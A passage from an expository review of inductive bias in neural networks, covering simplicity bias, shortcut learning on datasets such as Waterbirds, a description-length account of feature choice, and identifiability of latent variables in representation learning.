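Batterman and Woodward's own account of images starts from photographs of trees, rocks and a stream that Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek took in a New Jersey park in the 1990s. Ruderman and Bialek measured how much the brightness varied at each spatial frequency k, where low frequencies correspond to large shapes and high frequencies to fine detail. The variation followed the formula

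S(k) = A / k^(2−η), with η = 0.19.

Doubling the frequency divides the variation by about 3.5, whether the shapes are large or small. An image of random pixels would have equal variation at every frequency. The pattern held when Ruderman turned every pixel either black or white, with η changing only to 0.20.

Ruderman explained the formula by imagining someone who drops cardboard shapes of many sizes on the ground, each painted a single shade of grey, so that they partly cover one another. Two points on the same shape have the same brightness, while two points on different shapes have unrelated brightness. The average squared difference between points at distance x is then

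D(x) = P(x) D_same + (1 − P(x)) D_diff,

where P(x) is the probability that both points are on the same shape, and D_same and D_diff are the average squared differences within one shape and between two. As x grows, P(x) falls and D(x) rises. If the shapes have a suitable mix of sizes, the picture has the same statistics at any magnification, as real photographs do. The statistics of photographs thus reflect the fact that the world contains fairly uniform objects of many sizes, some in front of others.

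Later studies found related patterns in the data sets used to train networks. Noam Levi and Yaron Oz found that the correlations between pixels follow similar power laws in several image collections, including handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. Maria Refinetti, Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt found that networks first use the average values of pixels to tell classes apart, then correlations between pairs, and later correlations among larger groups. Batterman and Woodward argue that recognizing objects requires the correlations among larger groups. In their test on handwritten digits, correlations among three pixels distinguished the digits much better than correlations between two.

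Batterman and Woodward propose that networks do well on images because the bias of gradient descent matches the structure of images. Gradient descent favours functions with a low norm, which mostly change gradually, and the brightness of an image also changes gradually except at the edges of objects. Tables of data, such as customer records, lack this structure because neighbouring columns may be unrelated. In the studies Batterman and Woodward cite, networks did considerably worse on tables than methods based on decision trees.

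The results on tabular data fit this account, but its main step, from smooth images to smooth classifiers, is still a conjecture, as Batterman and Woodward acknowledge. An image is smooth when brightness changes gradually between neighboring pixels, which is different from a classifier's answer changing gradually between similar images. A function could respond abruptly to small changes in smooth images, so the smoothness of photographs doesn't by itself show that smooth classifiers will label them correctly.

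### A case where the bias leads to the truth

In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) prove that a network's simplicity bias leads it to the true rule in one simplified setting. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and each label is a weighted sum of them plus noise, y = β·x + noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and may have far more units than there are training examples, so it could fit all the noise.

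They prove that it won't do so if its starting weights are small enough and the number of examples is at least on the order of d³ log d. Training instead ends at a nearly linear function, close to the one ordinary least squares, the standard statistical method, would give. More training doesn't change this result, which holds for any number of hidden units, with a probability that approaches 1 as the units and examples increase.

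At the start of training, the weights are so small that the network's output is almost zero. Each hidden unit's weight vector then changes direction much faster than it changes size. It turns towards the average of y times x over the examples that activate the unit, or towards the negative of that average if the unit's output weight is negative.

The proof assumes that x and −x are equally likely. Apart from noise, y times x equals (β·x)x, which is the same for x and −x. So with unlimited data, the average of y times x over the half of the inputs that activate a unit would be the same for every unit. This average points almost exactly along β, because the proof also assumes that the input numbers are nearly uncorrelated. With few examples, the averages vary from unit to unit, and the units turn in many different directions. With enough examples, the units all end up pointing nearly along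 β or −β.

The weights then grow, and the units behave like two large ones. One ReLU unit computes max(0, z) and the other computes max(0, −z). Subtracting the second from the first gives z, so together they produce a nearly linear function. No units remain in other directions to fit the noise in individual examples.

This differs from benign interpolation, because the network does well by not fitting its training data perfectly. Its error above the noise level shrinks in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of examples. The hidden units also respond to β·x, the quantity that determines the label, so the network represents the right variable and computes nearly the right function. But the theorem assumes that the true rule is linear, so the bias matches the data by assumption.

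The proof also needs some artificial conditions, such as that no input has a value of β·x too close to zero. Boursier and Flammarion dropped the most artificial ones in an experiment with five input numbers and 10,000 hidden units. With fewer than about 3,000 examples, the network fit the noise and did much worse on new data than least squares. With more examples, it stopped fitting all the noise and did almost as well as least squares. The share of hidden units pointing nearly along the least-squares direction or its opposite rose from 31% with 500 examples to 91% with 5,000.

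They saw similar behaviour in experiments with a more complex true rule. They conjecture that hidden units will turn towards only a few directions whenever a small network generated the labels, but they haven't proved it.

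## When does a preference for simple functions mislead?

A preference for simple functions misleads a network when an easy rule works well on the training data but fails on other data. Boursier and Flammarion's data contained no such rule, because only one quantity predicted the label. There are usually several ways to guess a photograph's label, and the easiest may have nothing to do with the object in the picture.

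### Shortcut learning

Shortcut learning means relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not under changed conditions. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the standard example, the Waterbirds data set, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They combined photographs of birds with new backgrounds, so that waterbirds mostly appeared in front of water and landbirds in front of land. The task is to tell the two kinds of bird apart. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

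They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it labelled every training image correctly, including those 56. It then labelled 97.3% of new images correctly overall, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Another network classified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and its training data included few blond men. Its accuracy was 94.8% overall but 41.1% in the worst group.

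The bird network had probably memorized many of the exceptions instead of learning what makes a bird a waterbird. Sagawa and colleagues made memorization harder in two ways, both of which usually lead to simpler functions. In this case more simplicity reduced accuracy in the worst group, which fell to 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights and to 6.7% with fewer training steps.

Accuracy in the worst group rose to 84.6% and 86.0% when they combined the same measures with a different training goal, reducing the error of whichever group was doing worst. But someone must record the background of every training image, so this method works only for shortcuts people already know about.

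### An extreme preference for the simplest feature

Backgrounds and birds in Waterbirds differ in many ways besides simplicity, so the dataset alone doesn't show that simplicity causes the failure. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) therefore designed data in which they controlled how simple each feature was. Paren credits them with the first study to focus on the harm simplicity bias can do.

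Shah and colleagues used inputs with 50 features, each of which determined the label perfectly on its own. They counted a feature as simpler if its rule needed fewer cuts to separate the two classes. One feature needed a single cut, with one class on each side of zero. The other 49 needed four cuts each, because the classes alternated in five stretches along a line.

To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its connection with the labels and leaves everything else unchanged. Shuffling the simple feature lowered the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex features at once changed none of the predictions and hardly affected the networks' confidence. The result was the same when a network had 249 complex features and one simple one. The networks could use the complex features, since they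 reached 100% accuracy with them once the researchers removed the simple one.

Shah and colleagues found the same thing with images of a handwritten digit above a photograph. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four well-known image networks used only the digit, although one of them told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

They also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. In the proof, each input consists of d numbers. One is a simple feature, one is a feature with three stretches, and the rest are noise. Training makes the weights on the simple feature roughly √d times as large as those on the three-stretch feature.

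In another experiment, the networks used the simple feature even though it was less reliable than the complex ones. The simple feature carried no information in 10% of the examples, so a rule based on it could be right at most 95% of the time. The complex features, now with seven stretches each, still predicted the label perfectly. The researchers tried 180 combinations of training settings for each of six network sizes. Even the best networks relied only on the simple feature and were 94–95% accurate on new data from the training distribution, so the bias reduced accuracy even without a shift in the data.

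Two common remedies failed, including ensembling, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. Ensembling helps if the networks make different mistakes. When all the features were equally complex, the networks relied on different ones, and an ensemble of ten was about 20 percentage points more accurate than a single network. But when one feature was simple and noisy, every network relied on it and made the same mistakes, so accuracy stayed at 75% no matter how many networks the researchers combined.

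The other remedy, adversarial training, trains the network on inputs altered slightly to fool it. For the images of digits and photographs, this raised accuracy on altered inputs from about 0% to at least 98%, but the networks still did not use the photographs.

### What later work has changed

A network may encode a feature that its output ignores. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports retraining only a network's last layer, on a small data set in which the background no longer predicted the type of bird. This matched or outperformed the best methods of the time. The earlier layers must therefore have already encoded features of the birds, and the last layer had given the backgrounds too much weight.

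Retraining the last layer works less well when the shortcut predicts the label perfectly. For images that paired digits with photographs, *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) found that retraining raised accuracy from 49.24% to 68.12%, while a baseline network reached 87.75%. Before retraining, the network could still tell broad categories such as animals and vehicles apart 96.83% of the time, so the shortcut seems to have interfered only with learning finer distinctions.

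Noise also affects which features a network learns. According to *Freeze then Train* (2022), a network trained in the ordinary way learns the useful features only if they are much less noisy than the shortcut. Otherwise, its features can be worse than those it had before training on the task.

*Complexity Matters* (2024) found that networks learn the shortcut and the useful feature at the same time, and that an easier shortcut slows down the learning of the useful feature. The shortcut stays in the representation even after the network has learned the useful feature well. In the image networks that *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) examined, earlier layers did most of the shortcut encoding and later layers lost the useful feature, so there is no single layer to repair.

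*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* suggests that features from the middle of training may be more useful under new conditions than those from the end, because the bias toward simple functions grows stronger late in training. Its experiments on images support this.

Counting cuts measures simplicity only for specially designed data, and theory has since moved beyond it. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) rigorously defined simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer and showed that these networks have it. In Paren's summary of their idea, a simple feature depends on only a few directions in the input space.

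More data can also change which feature a network uses. Shah and colleagues' networks kept using the less reliable feature with 40,000 examples. In one of Paren's experiments, the inputs contained two parity features, one that was 85% reliable and another whose length and reliability Paren varied. With 80,000 or more examples, both plain networks and Transformers learned to use the better feature in every case.

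### How the amount of data changes the choice

Marty and colleagues explain such changes with Rissanen's minimum description length principle, which adds the length of a rule to the length of the data encoded with its help. Here the data are the labels. Some of the bits that encode them are unavoidable because the labels are partly random, and their number is the same whichever rule we use. Leaving them out, the learner picks the rule p with the lowest value of

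L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the length of the rule in bits, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the excess data cost. This is the average number of extra bits per label that we need because we use p instead of the true probabilities.

Suppose we have bird photographs from several nature reserves, and three rules compete. The shortcut looks for water in the background. The robust rule looks at the bird's beak and feet. The environment-specific rule recognizes each reserve from small details and uses what is typical there, such as which birds tend to stand near water. Here are some invented costs:

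| Rule | Length of rule | Excess bits per label | Total, N = 1,000 | Total, N = 20,000 | Total, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 50 | 0.10 | **150** | 2,050 | 10,050 |
| Robust | 400 | 0.03 | 430 | **1,000** | 3,400 |
| Environment-specific | 2,400 | 0 | 2,400 | 2,400 | **2,400** |

The robust rule is 350 bits longer than the shortcut but saves 0.07 bits per label, so it gives a shorter total description length once N exceeds 350/0.07 = 5,000. The environment-specific rule is 2,000 bits longer than the robust rule and saves a further 0.03 bits per label, so it gives the shortest total once N exceeds 2,000/0.03 ≈ 66,700.

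More data therefore helps at first and later does harm. Below 5,000 examples, the shortcut makes too few mistakes to outweigh the extra length of the robust rule. Its mistakes accumulate with further examples until they do, and the learner switches to the robust rule. But the robust rule also makes mistakes on the training distribution, so with enough data the learner switches again, to a longer rule that includes the peculiarities of each reserve. This third rule is the most accurate on new photographs from the same reserves, but it can fail in a reserve that wasn't in the training data. Between the two switches, simplicity bias keeps the learner from adopting it.

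The range depends on all three rules. If the shortcut were more reliable, with an excess of 0.05 bits, the learner would keep it until N = 17,500. If its excess were 0.03 bits or less, the robust rule would never give a shorter total description than the shortcut, however much data there was. If the environment-specific rule took only 500 bits, the learner would switch to it directly from the shortcut at N = 4,500 and never use the robust rule.

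Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps because it shortens the description of complex rules. If pretraining on other photographs had shortened the robust rule's description from 400 bits to 150, the learner would switch to that rule at about 1,400 examples. By the same reasoning, pretraining could also make the learner switch to an environment-specific rule sooner.

### The coloured-digit experiment

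To test the account, Marty and colleagues trained small networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. They used two colour schemes, one with low digits in green and high digits in red, and the other with the colours reversed.

For the choice between a shortcut and a robust rule, colour alone gave the right answer for the 75% of images that used the same scheme, while the digit's shape gave it for every image.

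To test whether a network would learn a robust rule or an environment-specific one, the researchers applied each of two colour schemes to half the images, so colour alone could not predict the label. They also flipped 15% of the labels before colouring the digits, which limited a rule based on shape to 85% accuracy. A column of 32 pixels at the edge of each image held one of 100 random patterns, 50 for each scheme. A network that memorized all the patterns could identify the scheme and then read the label from the colour, even when the label had been flipped.

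To measure the length of each rule, the researchers removed all useful information from the images except one feature, trained networks on more and more examples, and added up the excess error on new examples before the network had fully learned the feature. A rule is short by this measure if the network learns it from few examples. They then predicted the number of examples at which a different rule would give the shortest description of the data, and compared this with the number at which trained networks began to rely more on another feature.

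As the data increased, the networks switched from colour to shape in one setting and from shape to the patterns in the other. Across all versions of the task, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. The networks switched to shape earlier when colour was less reliable, and switched away from shape later when the set of patterns was larger. The theory predicts a sudden jump, but real networks changed gradually.

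This is good evidence that the trade-off determines which feature these networks use. But the rule lengths come from how quickly the same kind of network learns each feature, so the result doesn't show that networks prefer short programs. The networks had only two hidden layers, and each candidate rule used separate features. Marty and colleagues expect real tasks to have many partly useful features that a network can blend.

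It's also unclear whether the account covers Shah and colleagues' noisy feature. That feature was uninformative in 10% of the examples, so relying on it requires an extra 0.1 bits per label, or 4,000 bits over 40,000 examples. Either the seven-stretch rule took over 4,000 more bits to encode in those networks than the simple one, or they failed to find the rule that needs the fewest bits in total.

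### Tasks that need less simplicity bias

If simplicity bias comes largely from a network's design, a different design might suit some tasks better. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and colleagues tested this by searching automatically for activation functions. Their program represented the activation function as a curve made of about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines. It repeatedly trained a fresh network with the current curve, measured the error on examples held back from training, and adjusted the curve to reduce that error. They then used the finished curve to train new networks in the ordinary way.

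For sorting images into classes, the new curves were barely better than ReLU. The results changed when the researchers asked for a number instead of a class, using the same images. For example, the network had to output a value on a scale from −1 to 1 that stood for the digit in the picture. Networks with four hidden layers then had these accuracies after rounding to the nearest class:

| Images | ReLU | Learned curve |
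|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 76.7% | 79.7% |
| Clothing | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| House numbers | 42.9% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.1% | 22.6% |

Teney and colleagues attribute the improvement to functions that change more sharply. More complex functions were more accurate when the networks had to output a number, but not when they had to choose a class.

They also used 16 tabular data sets. Small changes in a table can matter a great deal, as when a sale falls on a Sunday instead of a Monday. ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, as in the studies that Batterman and Woodward cite, but networks with learned curves closed the gap. The best networks had a separate curve for each column and sometimes beat the trees. But the ideal level of complexity varied, and for some tables the simple functions of ReLU networks were nearly as good.

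The largest gains came on 22 mathematical tasks, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 27. A single curve designed for all of them raised the average score from 19.9% to 61.5%. On the addition task, a learned curve made training about ten times faster. It also nearly eliminated "grokking", in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data.

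These results don't show that such tasks need a preference for complexity. Teney and colleagues conclude that simplicity is only one aspect of inductive bias. The curves for addition looked like sine waves, which suit a function that repeats. On the house numbers, networks with learned curves and ReLU networks had different accuracies even when their functions were equally complex.

Changing the activation function could also change which features a network used. On images that combined digits with photographs, ReLU networks relied on the digits and did no better than chance when only the photographs were informative. Networks with an activation function designed for the photographs used them more, but with enough training these networks still relied mainly on the digits. To design that function, the researchers needed validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, so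 they had to know which feature they wanted the network to use. All their networks were small, and they don't claim that the method would improve the best current models.

### What decides whether the bias helps

Simplicity bias helps if the true rule is simple for the learner to represent. For example, an image network that favours low frequencies is better suited to large shapes than to fine textures. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that, on images where texture matters most, networks relied on a few low-frequency features even though the high-frequency ones predicted better. The right rule may also be simpler for some groups than for others. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) shows that simplicity bias can then put the group with the more complex rule at a disadvantage, even when the data are balanced and contain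 no obvious shortcut.

The training data must also include cases where the true rule and competing rules give different answers. The control panel data had no such cases, and Waterbirds had only a few such images. Errors in the inputs can even make a false rule predict better than the true one. Suppose the true answer is yes only if three bits are all on, every combination is equally common, and each recorded bit has a 25% chance of being wrong. When the record shows all three bits on, the chance that all three really are on is 0.75³, or 42%. The best prediction is no even then, so the best rule for the noisy data is "always no". Once the recordings become accurate, that rule is wrong whenever all three bits are on.

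In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that, for randomly chosen functions of a few bits, Transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs but usually failed to learn the true function. The researchers blame simplicity bias combined with the fact that the best rule for noisy inputs is usually simpler than the true function. In the three-bit example, though, even a learner without a simplicity bias would choose "always no" given enough noisy data.

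Majority (with an odd number of bits) and parity are exceptions, because the true rule is also the best rule for noisy inputs. The simplicity bias helped in these cases. On majority tasks with modest noise, the median of 300 Transformers did better than the best of 300 LSTMs, an older kind of network with less simplicity bias.

The amount of data matters as Marty and colleagues describe, but only if training can find the better rule. Paren gave networks five easy features that were each 60% reliable and a harder one that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both plain networks and Transformers memorized nearly all the training data, and neither learned the harder feature once that feature was long enough. Unlimited fresh examples helped the plain networks, but the Transformers often did worse because they could no longer memorize the data and had trouble learning anything else.

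Finally, it matters whether and how conditions change. The Waterbirds network would stay 97.3% accurate as long as the mix of birds and backgrounds stayed the same. Methods that correct for one change may not work for another. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the data set's rarest group, the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods fell notably.

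A stronger simplicity bias can also make a network more robust to new conditions. Shah and colleagues had suggested that the bias might explain both failures under new conditions and vulnerability to adversarial inputs, which are altered specifically to fool a model. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) varied the bias in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, by smoothing its activation function or rescaling its internal values. They measured the bias by how much more the model responded to low frequencies than to high ones. After further training on particular tasks, models with a stronger bias did better under new conditions, including on photographs of wild animals. Models with a weaker bias were better at resisting adversarial inputs.

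## Can data alone reveal the variables that produced them?

Data alone usually can't reveal the variables that produced them, because different sets of latent variables can produce exactly the same data. A few photographs of waterbirds on land can disprove a rule that classifies birds by background. But if every possible photograph is equally likely under two sets of latent variables, we need further assumptions about the world to choose between them. A preference for simplicity helps only if the true variables are the simplest.

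### What identifiability means

A statistical model is identifiable if different values of its parameters always give different distributions of data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate this with a coin. We can learn a coin's probability of landing heads by tossing it enough times. But suppose a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a bell curve and reporting heads if the number is above zero. A curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 gives 69% heads, and so does a curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 4. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, so we can't learn the mean from any number of tosses. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) concludes more generally that without identifiability, even infinite data and computation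 can't guarantee that a representation reflects the ground truth.

Theorems about latent variables nearly always leave something undetermined. Suppose a scene contains a cup at position c and a knife at position k:

| What the theorem leaves undetermined | What a model might learn instead of c and k |
|---|---|
| Order and sign | −k and c |
| Order, sign and scale | 3k and −2c |
| Order, and a one-to-one function of each variable | k³ and eᶜ |
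| Linear mixing | c + k and c − 2k |

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, also describe recovering variables in blocks, where variables may mix within a block but not between blocks. For example, a model might mix the cup's position with its colour but keep both separate from the knife's variables.

Linear mixing does no harm if someone only wants to read off a variable, but it can matter when they want to change one. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. Suppose the robot's model contains the cup's position c and the knife's position k only as the mixtures c + k and c − 2k. A weighted sum of the mixtures gives the cup's position exactly, but changing just one of them moves both objects.

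*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats the "ground-truth" variables in such theorems as reference points for stating which distinctions someone can recover, not as the one correct list of what exists.

### The rotation problem

Suppose c and k are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A camera turns them into an image, x = g(c, k). We now define two new variables by rotating the old ones through 45 degrees:

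a = (c + k)/√2 and b = (k − c)/√2.

The probability density of c and k is proportional to e^(−(c² + k²)/2). Since a² + b² = c² + k², the new variables a and b have the same density, so they are also independent standard Gaussians.

A second model can draw a and b at random, compute c = (a − b)/√2 and k = (a + b)/√2, and then apply g. It produces the same images with the same probabilities, although its latent variables are mixtures of the two positions. In general, if z is a list of independent standard Gaussians and R is any rotation, then Rz with the decoder g∘R⁻¹ gives the same data as z with g. There are infinitely many rotations, and no amount of data favours one over another.

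Statisticians have known about this problem for decades from factor analysis, where the process g is linear. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that many deep generative models also start from Gaussian latent variables, so they have the same problem.

### Why non-Gaussian sources help

If the process is linear, the problem disappears when the latents have other distributions. Suppose c and k are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then a is −√2, 0 or √2. When a is 0, b is √2 or −√2; otherwise, b is 0. The rotated variables a and b are no longer independent, so a learner that looks for independent variables can reject them.

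Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent sources from observations that mix them. Adding independent variables generally gives a distribution closer to a Gaussian, or bell curve, so one way to undo the mixing is to search for the weighted sums of the observations that look least Gaussian. Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s that a linear mixture of independent sources is identifiable up to order, sign and scale if at most one source is Gaussian. Neuroscientists use ICA to separate recordings of brain activity into their sources.

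Non-Gaussian data can also reveal which of two variables causes the other. If x₁ and x₂ are both Gaussian, a linear equation that predicts x₂ from x₁ fits exactly as well as one that predicts x₁ from x₂. If the variables aren't Gaussian, the leftover error is independent of the predictor only in the true causal direction. This assumes that the relation is linear and that no hidden third variable affects both.

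### Why nonlinear mixing is harder

Independence is not enough to identify the sources if the process can be any smooth function, even when the sources are non-Gaussian. Darmois showed this in 1952 with a construction that works for any pair of continuous variables, such as people's heights and weights. We keep each person's height and replace their weight with its percentile among people of the same height. At every height, the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so they are independent of height. Height and percentile together determine weight, so these two independent variables explain the data, whether or not they produced it.

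But we could have kept weight and replaced height with its percentile among people of the same weight. This gives a different pair of independent variables that also reproduce the data. We could even have started from some mixture of height and weight. Assuming particular distributions for the latent variables doesn't help, because we can transform each new variable to have any distribution we like.

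In the late 2010s, many researchers hoped to learn "disentangled" representations from unlabelled images, with each learned number tracking one factor, such as an object's position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. For any set of two or more independent, continuous hidden variables, there are infinitely many other sets that have the same distribution but in which each variable depends on all the original ones. For example, if the original variables are evenly spread between 0 and 1, we can transform each to follow a bell curve, rotate them together, and transform the results back to an even spread.

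They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images with known factors. In each model, one network compressed an image into ten numbers and another rebuilt the image from them, while a penalty encouraged the numbers to be independent. The researchers compared six methods, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices in training. The method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed. (The scores have problems of their own: *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) found systematic differences between them, and *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) shows that each relies on assumptions that may not hold.)

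The researchers also could not find a reliable way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors. When they chose settings that had worked well on one data set by one metric and tested them on another data set by another metric, those settings matched or beat a random choice only 54.9% of the time.

### What restores identifiability

Knowing when or where each observation was made can be enough. Suppose c and k are Gaussian again and we photograph the scene on two days. Both have variance 1 on Monday, but on Tuesday the cup moves more and c has variance 4. The covariance of a and b is half the difference between the variances of k and c, so it is 0 on Monday and −1.5 on Tuesday. A learner that knows which day each photograph comes from can therefore reject the rotated variables, because they are independent only on Monday, while the true positions are independent on both days.

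Hyvärinen and Morioka extended this idea to nonlinear processes in 2016. The density of an image depends on the density of its latents and on how much g stretches or squeezes the space around them. The stretching is the same every day, so it cancels when we compare one day with another. This leaves a set of linear equations, which determine some function of each latent if there are enough days and they differ enough. In the simplest models this function is the square, so we can't recover the latent's sign. The extra information could be a patient's identity or the country where the data were collected instead of the day.

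The order of observations helps in a similar way. If the cup and the knife move independently, the cup's position now is unrelated to the knife's position a second ago or at any other time. Each time gap gives the learner another condition to check.

Interventions can help too. If someone moves only the cup, c changes and k doesn't, but both a and b change. Some of the methods that Li and colleagues list require the variables that an intervention can't affect to stay the same. To use them, a researcher has to know something about what the intervention affected.

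Another approach assumes that each latent affects only part of the observation. Suppose the cup affects pixels 1 to 3 and the knife affects pixels 3 to 5, for a total of six links between variables and pixels. The rotated variables each affect all five pixels, for a total of ten links. Zheng and colleagues start from a representation that is correct up to a rotation and choose the rotation with the fewest links. They prove that this recovers the true latents, up to order and sign, if no two latents affect exactly the same set of observed variables and if the effects of different latents on an observed variable don't cancel when we mix the latents.

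Researchers can also restrict the process g. Hyvärinen and colleagues cite proofs for processes made of linear pieces and for those in which each latent affects few observed variables. But a restriction can be so strict that only linear processes satisfy it, as when g must have as many outputs as inputs and never stretch or squeeze distances, even locally.

### Models that predict labels or words

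Models trained to predict labels or words are more constrained than models that only see unlabelled data. A typical classifier or language model turns an input x into a list of M numbers, f(x), at its last hidden layer. Each possible answer y has its own list, g(y). The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results to get a score, f(x)·g(y). The probability it assigns to y is proportional to e raised to that score.

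Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models give the same probabilities for every input, their last hidden layers are linear transformations of each other. For any two answers y₁ and y₂, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is

f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₂)),

and this must be equal in both models. M suitable pairs of answers give M linear equations, which we can solve to get f′(x) = A f(x), where f′ is the other model's layer and the matrix A is the same for every input. The proof needs at least M + 1 possible answers, so ten image classes can fix a layer of at most nine numbers. Language models choose among many thousands of tokens.

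In a two-layer linear network, a linear transformation can change the hidden layer without changing the output. The theorem shows that when two models make the same predictions, their last hidden layers can differ only by a linear transformation, however nonlinear the earlier layers are. But it assumes that the predictions match exactly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows that predictions can be close by the usual measure while the representations differ by more than a linear transformation.

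*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirement for enough varied answers. Some directions in the hidden layer may then not affect the predictions, and two models with the same predictions can differ in any way along those directions. In the parts that do affect the predictions, the models still match up to a linear transformation. Under suitable conditions, certain linear patterns also hold in either all models with the same predictions or none of them. One such pattern is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest".

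Two models can agree with each other and both scramble the true latents, so agreement doesn't show that their representations match the world. Showing that requires an assumption about how the labels arise. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) assumes that the log-odds of any two labels are a weighted sum of the true latents. Under this assumption, the part of the hidden layer that affects the predictions is a linear function of the latents. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) proves a similar result for latents that lie on a sphere. Even with such assumptions, the labels determine only the combinations of latents that affect them.

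The hidden layer also has to be large enough. Zhou and Klindt prove that if it has fewer dimensions than the number of independent combinations of latents the labels depend on, the best representation is generally nonlinear. In their test with eight such combinations, a nonlinear encoder predicted the label probabilities better than a linear one when the layer had two, four or six dimensions, and both were almost perfect when it had eight or ten. A network that is too small may therefore distort the latents because doing so improves its predictions.

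### Consistent representations and true ones

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, name the two properties these theorems establish. A representation is statistically identifiable if retraining the model always gives the same representation, apart from harmless changes. It is structurally identifiable if that representation also matches the latent variables behind the data. Roeder and colleagues' theorem establishes statistical identifiability, and Zhou and Klindt's establishes structural identifiability.

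Nelson and colleagues also extended statistical identifiability to earlier layers, where the rest of the network is nonlinear. Suppose the later layers never change the distance between nearby points by more than a factor of 1 + L. Then, up to a rotation, reflection or shift, the earlier representations from two training runs differ by at most a constant times

√(2L + L²).

If the later layers preserve distances exactly, L is 0 and there is no further difference. The guarantee weakens quickly as L grows, since the square root rises from 0.14 at L = 0.01 to 0.46 at L = 0.1. Independent component analysis can then remove most of the remaining rotation.

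They get from consistency to truth by assuming that the process behind the data also roughly preserves distances and that the network reconstructs its inputs perfectly. On artificial images, an ordinary autoencoder followed by independent component analysis did about as well as the best specialized methods. The same method helped a large model of microscope images separate biological differences between cells from differences between laboratory batches, which improved its performance on new kinds of data.

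### Learning from related observations

Some world models learn by comparing related observations, such as nearby video frames. Klindt and colleagues studied LeJEPA, a joint-embedding predictive architecture that learns this way. LeJEPA trains an encoder to give related observations similar codes. The encoder could do this by giving every observation the same code, so training also pushes the codes towards a standard Gaussian distribution.

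Suppose the true latents are independent standard Gaussians too, and each has a correlation of ρ between the two frames. A code that is linear in the latents has the same correlation. The quadratic part of a code has a correlation of only ρ² and the cubic part ρ³, so with ρ = 0.9 the correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes the paired codes less alike, so the best encoder is linear. Since its codes must be standard Gaussians, it can only rotate or reflect the true latents. In simulations that met these assumptions, LeJEPA recovered as many as 4,096 latents almost perfectly.

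Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse, that among worlds whose latents are independent, keep the same distribution over time and change with added noise, only those with Gaussian latents have this guarantee. With other distributions, the most predictable feature of a latent is a distorted version that keeps its values in order but changes the distances between them. Linear independent component analysis, by contrast, fails only when the latents are Gaussian. The results are compatible because LeJEPA learns from pairs and does not determine the rotation. Zheng and colleagues' search for the fewest links is designed to remove that rotation.

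The guarantees depend on the assumptions. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) considers models that predict each latent state from earlier ones. If the prediction errors are Gaussian and some further conditions hold, such a model recovers the latents up to a linear transformation and a shift, whatever their overall distribution. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) examines latents that don't lie in ordinary flat space, such as viewing directions, which form a sphere. In such spaces the Gaussian has no special status, and the distribution that training imposes on the codes should match the shape of the latent space.

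### When the assumptions are wrong

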